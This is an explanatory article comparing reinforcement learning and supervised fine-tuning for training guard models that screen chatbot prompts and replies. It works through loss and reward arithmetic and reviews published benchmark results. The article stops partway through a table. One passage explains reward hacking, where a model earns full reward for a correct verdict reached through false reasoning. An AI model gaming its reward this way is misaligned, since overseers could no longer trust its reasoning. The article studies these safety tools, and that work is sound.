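# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for training safety judgment models

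## What safety judgment models do and how the two training methods work

A safety judgment model reads a piece of text and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. Companies use these models to screen what users ask chatbots, what the chatbots answer, and what people post on social networks and marketplaces. Researchers also call them guard models, guardrails or moderators. Developers usually start from a general-purpose language model and train it further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the correct output and makes the model more likely to produce it. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own outputs and rewards the ones that end in the right decision.

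Researchers disagree about which method produces better moderators, partly because the models they compare often differ in more than training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually write out their reasoning before they decide, while models trained by SFT often do not.

### What goes in and what comes out

A neighbourhood buy-and-sell group might have the rule "Members may not sell, swap or give away prescription medicines." Someone posts, "Clearing out the bathroom cabinet. Half a box of amoxicillin, free to whoever can collect it." To see that the post breaks the rule, a reader has to know that amoxicillin is an antibiotic that is prescription-only in most countries, and notice that the rule covers gifts as well as sales.

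*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta presents such a case to a model. The input text combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model outputs a rationale (its written reasoning), a verdict (violation or no violation) and a probability.

That probability serves as a confidence score. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability the model gives to the verdict token, which is the word or piece of a word that states the verdict. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 and "safe" 0.2, and answers "unsafe", its confidence is 0.8. The platform chooses a threshold and flags every post whose probability of violation reaches it.

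A safety judgment model checks a chatbot conversation at two points, which *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. It judges the user's prompt alone before the chatbot sees it, then judges the prompt and the chatbot's reply together before the user sees the reply.

The input does not have to include the full policy. RSafe, Zheng and colleagues' model, receives a list of eighteen categories of harm with every case, and users can substitute their own list. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of guard models from Alibaba that receive only the names of 28 built-in categories, because training has already fixed what each name covers. The larger model in the family also accepts extra rules during use. The buy-and-sell group would need such a rule, since the built-in medicine category covers unqualified medical advice but not leftover antibiotics.

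### Three output designs

The simplest design outputs only a verdict, such as "unsafe" for the amoxicillin post. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built LeanGuard this way. It is an encoder with 395 million parameters, a network that takes in the whole text at once and generates no text. Developers can also train a generative language model to output only the verdict word.

Other models, such as *YuFeng-XGuard*, give the verdict first, as a short category code in the first token, and then explain it. Language models generate tokens in order, so the explanation cannot change the verdict. An operator can stop after the first token and request the explanation only when a human reviewer wants it.

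In the third design, the model reasons before it gives a verdict. RSafe's instructions tell the model to reason step by step between a pair of tags and then put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box. For the amoxicillin post, the model might write that the drug needs a prescription and that the rule mentions giving things away. The probability of "unsafe" then depends on what the model has just written. Na estimates that a reasoning guard needs about 100 times as much computation per verdict as LeanGuard, because it generates a hundred or so tokens one after another and runs a network about three times the size.

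A safety judgment model trained on written reasoning may not write out any reasoning when it is used. The model in *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, outputs only labels. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) starts training with written rationales, then compresses the reasoning into internal steps that never appear as text. A term like "reasoning-based guardrail" can therefore refer to the training data, the output, or both.

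### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs pairs of inputs and target outputs. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model currently gives to the target, and adjusts the model's weights to make that loss smaller. In label-only SFT the target is the verdict:

loss = −log p(verdict | input)

Suppose the label for the amoxicillin post is "unsafe". A model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. At 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11, and at 0.1 it rises to 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

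In rationale SFT the target is a written rationale together with the verdict. When the reasoning comes first, the loss has two terms:

loss = −log p(rationale | input) − log p(verdict | input, rationale)

*YuFeng-XGuard* uses the same sum in the other order, with the verdict first and the explanation conditional on it. In either order, the rationale term is a sum over every token in the rationale, so it can be much larger than the verdict term. For example, a rationale of 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, contributes about 53 to the loss, while a verdict with a probability of 0.6 contributes 0.51. Most of the training signal in this case concerns wording, and a model that would have reached the right verdict by another sound argument still incurs a loss for not reproducing the written one.

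People can write those rationales, slowly and at some expense, but more often a larger model does. For *YuFeng-XGuard*, large models such as Qwen3-235B-A30B and DeepSeek-R1 drafted a label and a rationale for each example, and a second, more capable model checked the drafts. The final training set had 2.8 million examples. Developers can also sample several rationales from the model they are training, discard those that end in the wrong verdict, and fine-tune the model on the rest. This method is close to reinforcement learning because it uses the label only to select among the model's own outputs.

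### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without target rationales. It needs only the label and an automatic check that the model's verdict matches it. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. On the amoxicillin post, one round of GRPO could go like this:

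1. The model reads the rule and the post and writes eight outputs, called rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ. Six conclude "unsafe". Two argue that nobody is selling anything and conclude "safe".
2. The check gives each correct verdict a reward of 1 and each wrong verdict a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 6/8 = 0.75. Correct rollouts now stand at +0.25 and wrong ones at −0.75.
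4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Correct rollouts end up with +0.58 and wrong ones with −1.73. These numbers are the rollouts' advantages.
5. It updates the weights, making every token in the correct rollouts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The next round starts with fresh rollouts.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In this example, six advantages of +0.58 offset two of −1.73. A rollout gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's average for the same input, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt. GRPO also doesn't need the second model that the older algorithm PPO trains to predict the expected reward, because it uses the group's average instead.

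If all eight rollouts correctly say "unsafe", the mean reward is 1, every difference from it is zero, and the model learns nothing from the post. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of GRPO that is most evident when tasks are too easy or too hard. SFT still provides a training signal in both cases. A model that gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 still has a loss of 0.11, and a model that is confidently wrong gets an especially strong correction.

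Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes. With seven of eight correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the single mistake receives −2.65. A single success among eight receives +2.65. Zheng and colleagues omit the division, so a single mistake among eight would receive only −0.875.

Implementations also differ in how they constrain training and what they reward. GRPO normally limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, so that one batch does not change the model too much. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Liu and colleagues dropped it after finding that their moderation results improved without it. RSafe earns part of its reward for following the required format. In an experiment with GRPO, *YuFeng-XGuard* split the reward equally between the safe-or-unsafe decision and the exact category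 of harm, and deducted 0.2 for a malformed output.

None of these rewards depends on the quality of the reasoning. A rollout that calls amoxicillin an opioid and concludes "unsafe" receives the same +0.58 on every token, including those in the false claim, as a rollout that reaches the same verdict through sound reasoning. This makes reward hacking possible, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

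### Precision, recall, F1 and R@P90

Suppose the buy-and-sell group receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rule, and the moderator runs the same model at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80 | 54 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 | 6 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 46 |
| Harmless posts left alone | 860 | 894 |
| Precision | 80/120 = 0.67 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
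| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 54/100 = 0.54 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of violations that the model catches. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Accuracy is less informative when violations are rare, because a model that flagged nothing would still classify 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly.

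R@P90 is recall at 90% precision. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 90% of flags are correct, then measures recall, which is 0.54 in this example. The measure suits a platform that must limit wrongful removals, and it can change a lot when F1 does not. Liu and colleagues report that on one of Meta's tasks, R@P90 rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts per input to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On a second task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range.

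R@P90 depends on how well the model ranks violations above harmless posts. Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of verdicts given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE).

### Separating the training method from the reasoning

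Whether a model reasons before its verdict and how its developers train it are separate choices, and together they give four combinations.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the verdict | Label-only SFT: raise the probability of the correct verdict | Reward a bare verdict |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Rationale SFT: reproduce a written rationale and its verdict | Reward verdicts that follow the model's own reasoning |

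Models that give a verdict and then explain it belong in the top row, since the verdict comes before any of the explanation.

Reinforcement learning is uncommon for models that output only a verdict. When the output is one of two words, sampling gives the developer little information, because the model already assigns a probability to each word and the label gives the correct one. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Narrow Decision Models* about verdict-only models that route court documents. When labels are known, they train directly on the model's probabilities. They say this reaches the same optimum as a reinforcement-learning reward for calibrated decisions, without the noise that sampling adds. The equivalence does not hold for a plain 1-or-0 reward, which favours certainty. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model writes free text before the verdict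 and nobody has a target for that text. Reinforcement learning and reasoning therefore tend to be used together, and many experiments compare supervised fine-tuning without reasoning to reinforcement learning with reasoning.

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO models that could reason before answering with SFT models that learned only the final token. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three sizes, on commonsense questions and content moderation, with 500 training examples for each task. The GRPO models were about 3% more accurate on average, which the researchers say they expected because of this difference in reasoning. The result is useful to anyone choosing between these two setups, but it can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning because the models also differed in whether they could reason.

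Reasoning alone may barely change a model's score or may raise it a lot. Na used SFT to train Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B twice on the same 127,465 examples with the same schedule, once with rationales in the target and once without. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a test of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. On an e-commerce benchmark that supplies new rules in the prompt, F1 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.49 without. On a second benchmark, which widened or narrowed existing categories, it was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.07 without. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Na's benchmarks mostly cover familiar harms, which a model can learn in training, whereas a model has to work out how to apply a rule it first sees in the prompt, much as with the amoxicillin post.

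The effect of reasoning also varies under reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues compared RSafe with a variant that lacked the reasoning stage. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies, the full model had an F1 of 0.832 and the variant 0.720. On OpenAI's moderation set, the variant scored slightly higher, with 0.780 compared to 0.764.

A fair test of the training method therefore stays within one row of the grid, with the same output design in training and in use. The GRPO experiment in *YuFeng-XGuard* comes close. Its authors took a model fine-tuned on two million examples, continued training it with GRPO on the same kind of data, and scored both versions in both output orders. On multilingual prompts the F1 scores were:

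| | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 76.25 | 76.46 | +0.21 |
| Reasoning first | 74.19 | 79.34 | +5.15 |

Comparing verdict-first SFT with reasoning-first GRPO would have shown a gain of 3.09 points, which overstates the effect of reinforcement learning on immediate verdicts and understates its effect on verdicts given after reasoning. The experiment also doesn't control for additional training, which only the GRPO version received, so some of the 5.15 points may come from the extra training itself.

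## The case for reinforcement learning

Public safety datasets record which prompts and replies are harmful, but they rarely explain why. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined four existing training sets and found that all of them had human labels but none included written reasoning. The case for reinforcement learning starts from this gap, because a developer who wants a model to reason before it decides can get labels from these datasets but no examples of good reasoning.

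A larger model can write the missing rationales. Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt, the chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked for the reasoning steps. For the amoxicillin post, GPT-4o would have been given the answer "unsafe" in advance, so its rationale might skip the hard part, noticing that the rule covers gifts as well as sales. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which presents another guard model, describes SFT as teaching a model to imitate mainly the surface patterns of outputs and explanation style. Yu, Li and colleagues say in *ProGuard* (2025) that a teacher model's rationales narrow the range of reasoning a model tries, and often make its reasoning long-winded once reinforcement learning begins.

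The developer could instead leave rationales out and fine-tune on verdicts alone. Zheng and colleagues object that such a model only learns to fit the categories in its training data. In their example, a user asks how to download Netflix shows without paying, and a guard model trained on violence and weapons, but not intellectual property, labels the question safe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes a similar point about traditional classifiers, which never see the policy and have to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. This objection is partly about the input, since a developer can put the policy in the prompt and still fine-tune on verdicts alone.

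RLVR needs only the labels already in the datasets. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes the aim as letting the model discover reasoning that works while the reward enforces the correct label. Results from that family of models provide some evidence for the argument. After SFT on written explanations, the model scored 80.63 on chatbot replies when it gave its verdict first and 78.34 when it reasoned first. GRPO closed that gap, with scores of 80.58 and 80.89 respectively. On user prompts, the order made almost no difference before or after GRPO. The developers concluded that the reasoning learned through SFT did not consistently support the verdict and might even distract from it.

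Supporters also point to mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has produced models that reason well, but safety judgment differs in ways that weaken the analogy. A correct answer to a long calculation is good evidence that the working was sound, because faulty working rarely produces the right number. A safety verdict has only two possible values, so a rollout with worthless reasoning can still be right half the time by chance. Liu and colleagues at Meta also note that moderation has no equivalent of a compiler to check the intermediate steps.

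### RSafe

RSafe, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2025, puts the argument into practice by omitting the SFT stage. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, on about 10,000 public examples, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases from each main source. The sources include ToxicChat and Aegis for user prompts, and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF for chatbot replies. The researchers added examples from OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to discourage over-flagging.

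For each example the model writes four rollouts, and a simple program scores them:

reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

The format score is 1 if the output contains reasoning between the required tags followed by a single answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 only if the output is correctly formatted and its verdict matches the label. Suppose α is 0.1 and the model writes four rollouts on the amoxicillin post. Two have the correct format and verdict, one has the correct format but the wrong verdict, "safe", and one has the correct verdict, "unsafe", but no tags. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.525. RSafe subtracts the mean, which gives advantages of +0.475, +0.475, −0.425 and −0.525, so the rollout with the correct verdict but no tags gets the lowest advantage.

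Training makes three passes through the data, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a frozen reference copy.

Zheng and colleagues compared RSafe with two reduced versions of itself and with GuardReasoner-8B. These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | RSafe without RL | RSafe without reasoning | RSafe | GuardReasoner-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 | 0.708 |
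| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| XSTest (replies) | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0.875 |

Reinforcement learning raised F1 on every set, with gains ranging from 0.006 on OpenAI's moderation set to 0.442 on XSTest. XSTest contains many harmless requests that look dangerous, and accuracy on it rose from 0.769 to 0.970. The accuracy and F1 scores on its 1,800 replies imply that the model correctly flagged about 124 harmful replies before training and about 120 after. Its total mistakes fell from about 416 to 54, so almost all of the improvement must come from harmless replies that it stopped flagging. On BeaverTails, by contrast, the same calculation implies that the model caught more harmful replies after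 training, about 1,390 compared with 1,175 before, and also raised fewer false alarms.

These are large gains, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is better than SFT. RSafe has no SFT stage, so removing the reinforcement learning leaves only the original Qwen model with RSafe's instructions in its prompt. The ablation therefore compares a model that has learned from 10,000 labels with one that has learned from none of them, and SFT on the same labels might have done as well or better. For example, OR-Bench contains the kind of harmless but alarming text that XSTest uses, so a model could improve on XSTest by learning from those examples under either method.

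The version without reasoning could have supplied the missing comparison if the researchers had trained it with label-only SFT, but they don't say how they trained it. Their appendix lists one training set and one group of settings, with no separate ones for this version. Since they present it as RSafe minus the reasoning component, they most likely applied GRPO to verdicts alone on the same 10,000 examples. In that case, it shows how much reasoning helps under reinforcement learning but provides no evidence about SFT. It would also be a weak substitute for a well-trained verdict-only model, because on five of the six sets it scored within 0.022 of the untrained model.

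### Against a model that learned from rationales

Of the models in RSafe's results, GuardReasoner-8B comes closest to a counterpart trained with supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Gao and colleagues built a training set of 127,544 examples with GPT-4o rationales, which average between three and four steps. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on it for three epochs.

They then added a second stage that used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs. The fine-tuned model wrote several outputs for each input, and so did three sister models that had learned from different parts of the data. The researchers kept the inputs that had drawn both correct and incorrect verdicts, about 15,000 for the 8B model, and paired one correct output with one incorrect output for each. The loss for each pair was:

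loss = −w × log σ(β × (change in log p(correct output) − change in log p(incorrect output)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each change is relative to the model before this stage. The loss falls as the correct output gains probability compared with the incorrect one. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to those changes. The weight w runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for inputs the models got wrong more often.

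This second stage resembles RLVR in that the models write the outputs and the label alone determines which one counts as better. The main difference is that DPO collects its outputs once, while GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the model changes. Comparing RSafe with GuardReasoner is therefore not purely a comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT. However, the DPO stage added little, raising average F1 across GuardReasoner's own three tasks from 83.34 after SFT to 84.04.

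RSafe scores higher than GuardReasoner on four of the six sets, by 0.004 to 0.046. It trails by 0.041 on BeaverTails and 0.059 on XSTest. Their unweighted averages over the six sets are about level, at 0.818 for RSafe and 0.821 for GuardReasoner, but RSafe used about a thirteenth as many examples and no rationales from GPT-4o.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in their starting point and data as well as their training method. On OpenAI's moderation set, the untrained Qwen model with RSafe's prompt scored 0.758, already higher than GuardReasoner's 0.718, so reinforcement learning doesn't explain that lead.

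RSafe's leads on ToxicChat and Aegis also depend on which version of each test the researchers used. When Liu, Gao and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, it had an F1 score of 78.79 on 2,853 ToxicChat prompts and 90.18 on 359 Aegis prompts. When Zheng and colleagues tested it, it scored 70.8 on 5,083 ToxicChat prompts and 83.5 on 1,964 Aegis prompts. On OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails, where both groups used the same number of examples, their scores for GuardReasoner agree to within half a point. RSafe might still be ahead on the smaller versions of ToxicChat and Aegis, but its published scores come from the larger ones.

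Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether a teacher's rationales do harm. They trained ProGuard, a guard model that judges both images and text, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only GRPO on about 87,000 labelled examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on 2,000 examples with rationales from GPT-4o before applying reinforcement learning. Across five tasks, each version did better on some measures, and the researchers declined to say which was better overall. ProGuard's reasoning was shorter, averaging 52 tokens compared with 114 for the version that began with GPT-4o's rationales.

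The experiment supported the complaint about long-winded reasoning, but the scores did not show that rationales hold a model back. Shorter reasoning is still useful because every token adds to the cost of a verdict. Both versions eventually went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment helps show whether to put SFT first, but not how SFT alone would have done.

### What reinforcement learning changed at Meta

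In December 2025, Liu and colleagues at Meta reported results on harder and messier material, three moderation tasks from the company's production systems. Their example input gives an account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, then sets out the policy as a series of steps. They trained Qwen models of seven and eight billion parameters with GRPO, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reinforcement learning sets were tiny for the field, with 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3, and they claim the method needs 10 to 100 times fewer labels than SFT.

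When the reward depended only on the verdict, performance soon stopped improving and the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The researchers therefore gave equal weight to four rewards: one for the correct verdict, one for the format, one for reasoning of a suitable length, and one for reasoning that met a written rubric. A judge model or human annotations supplied the rubric score. On Task 1, adding the length and rubric rewards raised the F1 of Qwen3 8B from 0.49 to 0.61, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.71), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, these results cast doubt on the claim that correct verdicts are enough to teach good reasoning, because someone had to specify what good reasoning looked like, although nobody had to write it out for each example.

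On Task 2 the Meta team examined what the training had actually changed. They took one model trained by SFT and another trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and sampled up to 32 answers from each on every input. They measured how often at least half of the answers were correct:

| Answers per input | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The researchers compared the model's accuracy on a single answer with the chance that at least one of several sampled answers was correct, and found that reinforcement learning had closed much of the gap. In their interpretation, the SFT model could already produce the correct answer on many of the inputs it got wrong, and reinforcement learning made it do so more reliably. They suggest that developers measure this gap before starting, as a loose upper limit on how much reinforcement learning could improve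 accuracy.

This reading is plausible because, under GRPO, a model can only learn from correct answers that it already gives some of the time. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe RSafe's reasoning as limited by the ability of the model they started from.

But reinforcement learning seems to have improved more than consistency. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers raised the SFT model from 0.72 to 0.77 without further training, about half the gain that reinforcement learning achieved with a single answer. Voting can't help with inputs on which a model is usually wrong. The rise from 0.77 to 0.83 at 32 answers therefore means that reinforcement learning made the model usually right on some of those inputs.

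Getting at least one correct answer in many tries is also unreliable evidence of ability when there are only two verdicts to choose from. A model that is right only 10% of the time on some input has a 97% chance of giving at least one correct verdict in 32 tries, without necessarily having a sound argument for it.

The original argument was that reinforcement learning lets a model find reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. Meta's results fit a more modest claim, that a capable model already reasons well enough some of the time and labels are enough to make it do so more often. That would still be a good reason to skip GPT-4o's rationales, but only if the starting model is strong. The Task 2 experiment also began with SFT and gave only one of the two models extra training, so it is more direct evidence for adding reinforcement learning to SFT than for replacing SFT.

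### Use at OpenAI

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning in production to train an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It began training the tool on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a verdict. In October 2025, the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. The release consists of two models with downloadable weights that classify content under a policy written by the developer.

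Safety Reasoner checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its Sora 2 video model as they produce it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI presumably finds the tool useful if it devotes this much computing power to it, but the reason may be flexibility more than accuracy, because OpenAI can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

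OpenAI has published less about how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard itself. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes the two models as fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models but does not name the training algorithm. It also says the training put no direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, which is consistent with rewarding only the verdicts.

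The same report gives scores on an internal test that applies several policies to each text at once. A model gets credit only if it is right about every policy, so one that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

| Model | Share of texts with every policy judged correctly |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
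| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

The gpt-oss models already reason before they answer, so the gains of 13.8 and 11.5 points come from the additional training, not from adding reasoning. Most comparisons separate these two effects less cleanly. The gains were smaller on public tests, where the larger model's F1 rose from 80.4% to 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set and from 76.7% to 79.3% on ToxicChat.

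As with RSafe, the baseline is a model not specially trained for moderation, and OpenAI published no version trained by SFT on the same labels. OpenAI does compare gpt-oss-safeguard with conventional classifiers in general terms. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard does when it reasons directly from the policy, and suggests that developers may prefer to train such a classifier for more complex risks.

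## The case for supervised fine-tuning

The main argument for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that a labelled safety dataset already contains the correct verdicts, so training should use them directly. SFT raises the probability of the correct verdict, whereas reinforcement learning samples a verdict and rewards the model based only on whether that verdict was right.

### Using the label directly

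Antunes and colleagues set out this argument for their court-document models. They analysed a form of reinforcement learning designed to produce calibrated decisions. The model samples an answer a, to which it had given the probability p_a, and receives this reward:

reward = c_a − p_a

Here c_a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a correct answer earns more when the model had given it a low probability. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, multiplies the reward by the gradient of log p_a, which is the change in the weights that makes the answer more probable. Averaged over all the answers the model might sample, the update is:

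Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The final sum is the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. On average, the algorithm just reduces this score. A developer who knows the label can compute the score from the model's probabilities and reduce it without sampling.

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 on the amoxicillin post. If it samples "unsafe", the reward is 0.4 and the update to its raw score for "unsafe" is 0.16. If it samples "safe", the reward is −0.4 and the update is 0.24. The average update is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.192, and the direct method gives this same update every time.

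Sampling does little harm in that example because both updates point the right way. It does much more harm when the reward is 1 or 0 and the model is confidently wrong. If the correct verdict is "unsafe" and the model gives it a probability of only 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct verdict and so give GRPO no training signal, while SFT moves the model toward the correct verdict every time.

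A label identifies the correct answer, which helps more when there are many possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are only two verdicts, but leaves 27 candidates if there are 28 categories of harm. Antunes and colleagues consider reinforcement learning the right tool when a developer can observe only the outcome of the action taken. For example, an office that sends a document to one department may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which department was right.

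Their case rests on the derivation, since none of their tests includes a model trained by reinforcement learning.

The obvious reply is that the label gives the verdict but not the reasoning. If a model reasons first, its probability of reaching the right verdict is a sum over every rationale it might write:

p(verdict | input) = Σ p(rationale | input) × p(verdict | input, rationale)

This sum can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible rationales. Rationale SFT avoids the problem by choosing one rationale for each example and treating it as correct. Reinforcement learning samples rationales instead, and if a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward equals the sum. Sampling is therefore a way to estimate the sum when the model reasons before giving its verdict, but it is wasteful when the model outputs only a verdict.

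If both the argument and the reply are right, reinforcement learning should add little to a model that gives its verdict first and more to one that reasons first.

### Alibaba's ablation

The GRPO experiment in *YuFeng-XGuard*, which scored a model fine-tuned on two million examples before and after GRPO, comes close to testing this prediction. These are the F1 scores outside the adversarial tests:

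| Test | SFT, verdict first | SFT + GRPO, verdict first | SFT, reasoning first | SFT + GRPO, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 78.54 | 79.75 | 78.39 | 79.84 |
| Chatbot replies | 80.63 | 80.58 | 78.34 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 76.46 | 74.19 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual replies | 78.51 | 78.21 | 76.42 | 78.55 |
| Safe completion, prompts | 89.32 | 89.91 | 88.58 | 90.53 |
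| Safe completion, replies | 53.87 | 54.93 | 53.17 | 54.76 |

The safe-completion tests check whether a guard lets constructive answers through. Across the six rows, GRPO raised F1 by an average of 0.5 points when the verdict came first and 2.5 points when the reasoning came first. Both versions in each comparison used the same output order, so adding reasoning can't explain the gains.

The pattern fits the prediction, but the larger gain may have another cause besides better reasoning. The SFT targets put the verdict before the explanation, so the SFT model was probably answering in an unfamiliar order when it had to reason first. GRPO may have helped partly by giving it practice with that order. SFT on targets that put the reasoning first, or the extra training that only the GRPO version received, might have closed some of the gap too.

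Reasoning-first GRPO, the most elaborate option, scored 3.09 points higher than verdict-first SFT, the simplest, on multilingual prompts and 1.30 points higher on ordinary prompts, but only 0.26 higher on replies and 0.04 higher on multilingual replies. A company that deployed the GRPO model would also have to wait for the whole explanation before getting a verdict.

Alibaba released a model trained with SFT alone. Its developers wanted immediate verdicts and found that GRPO improved these only marginally or inconsistently. SFT was also simpler to implement. They still considered GRPO valuable for detailed audits, where delay matters less, so their choice reflects the need for speed more than a judgment about which method is most accurate.

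The released model, trained on the full dataset, scored 82.8 on user prompts and 85.7 on replies with the verdict first. Both scores are well above either version's in the ablation. More data may have helped more than GRPO did, although the developers did not isolate the effect of the added data.

They also used SFT to teach the model to apply new rules without reasoning first. This is a hard test because Qwen3-8B did far worse on such rules without reasoning. When it gave its verdict first, the released model scored 0.91 on the e-commerce benchmark, about the same as Qwen3-8B with reasoning. On the benchmark that widened or narrowed existing categories, it scored 0.75, slightly higher than Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

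A larger model created the training examples by writing new rules for existing texts. Some rules kept the original verdict, and others reversed it. The amoxicillin post, for example, might appear once with a rule against giving away medicines and once with a rule that allows it. The model being trained has to use the rule, because the post alone no longer determines the answer. Alibaba built both the training examples and the benchmarks, and both include new categories and changes to existing ones, so the model may do worse on rules that other people write.

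### Changing what the model imitates

Supporters of reinforcement learning object that supervised fine-tuning on rationales makes a model copy a teacher's wording. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) addresses this objection by changing both the rationales and the loss. Its model, ARBITER, judges user prompts and is built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The starting model writes its own training rationales, without a larger teacher model. For each prompt, it separately writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then writes a deliberation comparing the two. For the amoxicillin post, it might first argue that the person only wants to avoid waste, then that strangers would be taking an antibiotic without a prescription.

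The model does all this without seeing the label, whereas GPT-4o saw it when writing GuardReasoner's rationales. The researchers then append the correct verdict and fine-tune the model on the whole sequence. Because the deliberation may have favoured the wrong side, they add a loss term that moves the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the argument that matches the label.

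The other change affects how much each part of the output counts toward the loss. Islam and colleagues average the loss within each part before adding the parts together. In the earlier example of a 150-token rationale, the rationale contributed about 53 to the loss and the verdict 0.51, so the verdict made up about 1% of the total. Averaging would reduce the rationale's contribution to 0.36, so with equal weights the verdict would make up 59% of the total.

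They tested the changes on three datasets, training a separate model on each. These are the F1 scores when the training and test examples came from the same dataset:

| Reasoning and loss | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary loss | 83.94 | 87.95 | 81.25 |
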